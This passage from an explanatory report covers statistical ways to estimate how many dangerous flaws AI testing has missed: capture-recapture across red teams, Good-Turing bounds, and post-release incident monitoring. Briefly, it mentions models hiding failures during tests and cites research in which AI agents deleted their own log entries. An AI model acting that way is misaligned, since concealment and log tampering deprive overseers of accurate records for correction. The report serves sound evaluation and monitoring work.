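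Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method gave underestimates when its assumptions weren't met. Two outside teams testing an AI model would fall in the range where the method was least accurate.

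A recent use of the method on AI agents suggests that an independent record would help. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, compared several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In an experiment with real data loss, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. This result depended on a third record, which showed the system's final state and so didn't rely on the logging software. Without it, the range contained the true number in only ten of those runs.

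Even with the third record, the method could fail without warning. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record couldn't show. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly any wider than before. So the teams' methods should be as different as possible. One team might use automated prompts while the other examines the model's internal workings. Two teams running similar benchmarks would find the same flaws too often, and the small number found by only one team would wrongly suggest that few had been missed.

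The teams also need to agree on what counts as the same flaw. In another of Theodoro's simulations, matching log entries by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%. AI flaws have no identifiers, and if the teams treat two different ways around a safeguard as one flaw, they will overestimate the overlap and underestimate how much is left.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

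A single team can get a related figure from its own results by counting the kinds of failure it has seen exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions include 12 such kinds, the chance that the next session will contain a new kind is roughly 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians first used for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. A large number of one-off failures suggests that many other kinds remain to be found.

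*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The bound uses the same betting approach as the anytime-valid tests described earlier. A developer can keep testing until it falls below a limit, such as 1%. On records of real coding sessions, the bound was tighter than a standard Good-Turing bound that is valid for only one look at the data.

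The simplest version of the bound assumes that the test sessions resemble real use and that someone labels every failure correctly. Li and colleagues have extended it to other mixes of tasks and to imperfect AI judges. But the bound covers only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are. A 0.1% chance may be acceptable for a formatting error and far too high for help with a weapon. Testers also won't count failures that they can't recognise or that the model hides during tests.

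### Incidents after release

Some misses become known only when they cause harm. OpenAI looks for safety incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, regulators and the press. An incident can reveal a danger that none of the tests could detect, because it doesn't depend on anyone having designed the right test.

Incidents still give an incomplete count. In the running example, 20 releases would pass about 20 dangerous categories in total. If each had a 10% chance of causing an incident that someone noticed and traced to the model, there would be a 13% chance of seeing none. A dangerous ability might go unused for a year, or a criminal might use it secretly. Logs can also be incomplete. Theodoro cites research in which AI agents deleted their own log entries, sometimes without being asked.

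When an incident happens, the developer should find out where the screen failed. The sweep may have cleared the category, the deep test may have missed the danger, or the harm may not have been on the list. Each failure needs a different repair, and spending more on deep tests would fix only the second. The developer should also recheck any later or derived models that relied on the same clearance. But for the most severe harms, such as a released virus, waiting for an incident is not an acceptable way to measure a sweep, so developers have to rely on audits and planted failures despite their wide margins of error.
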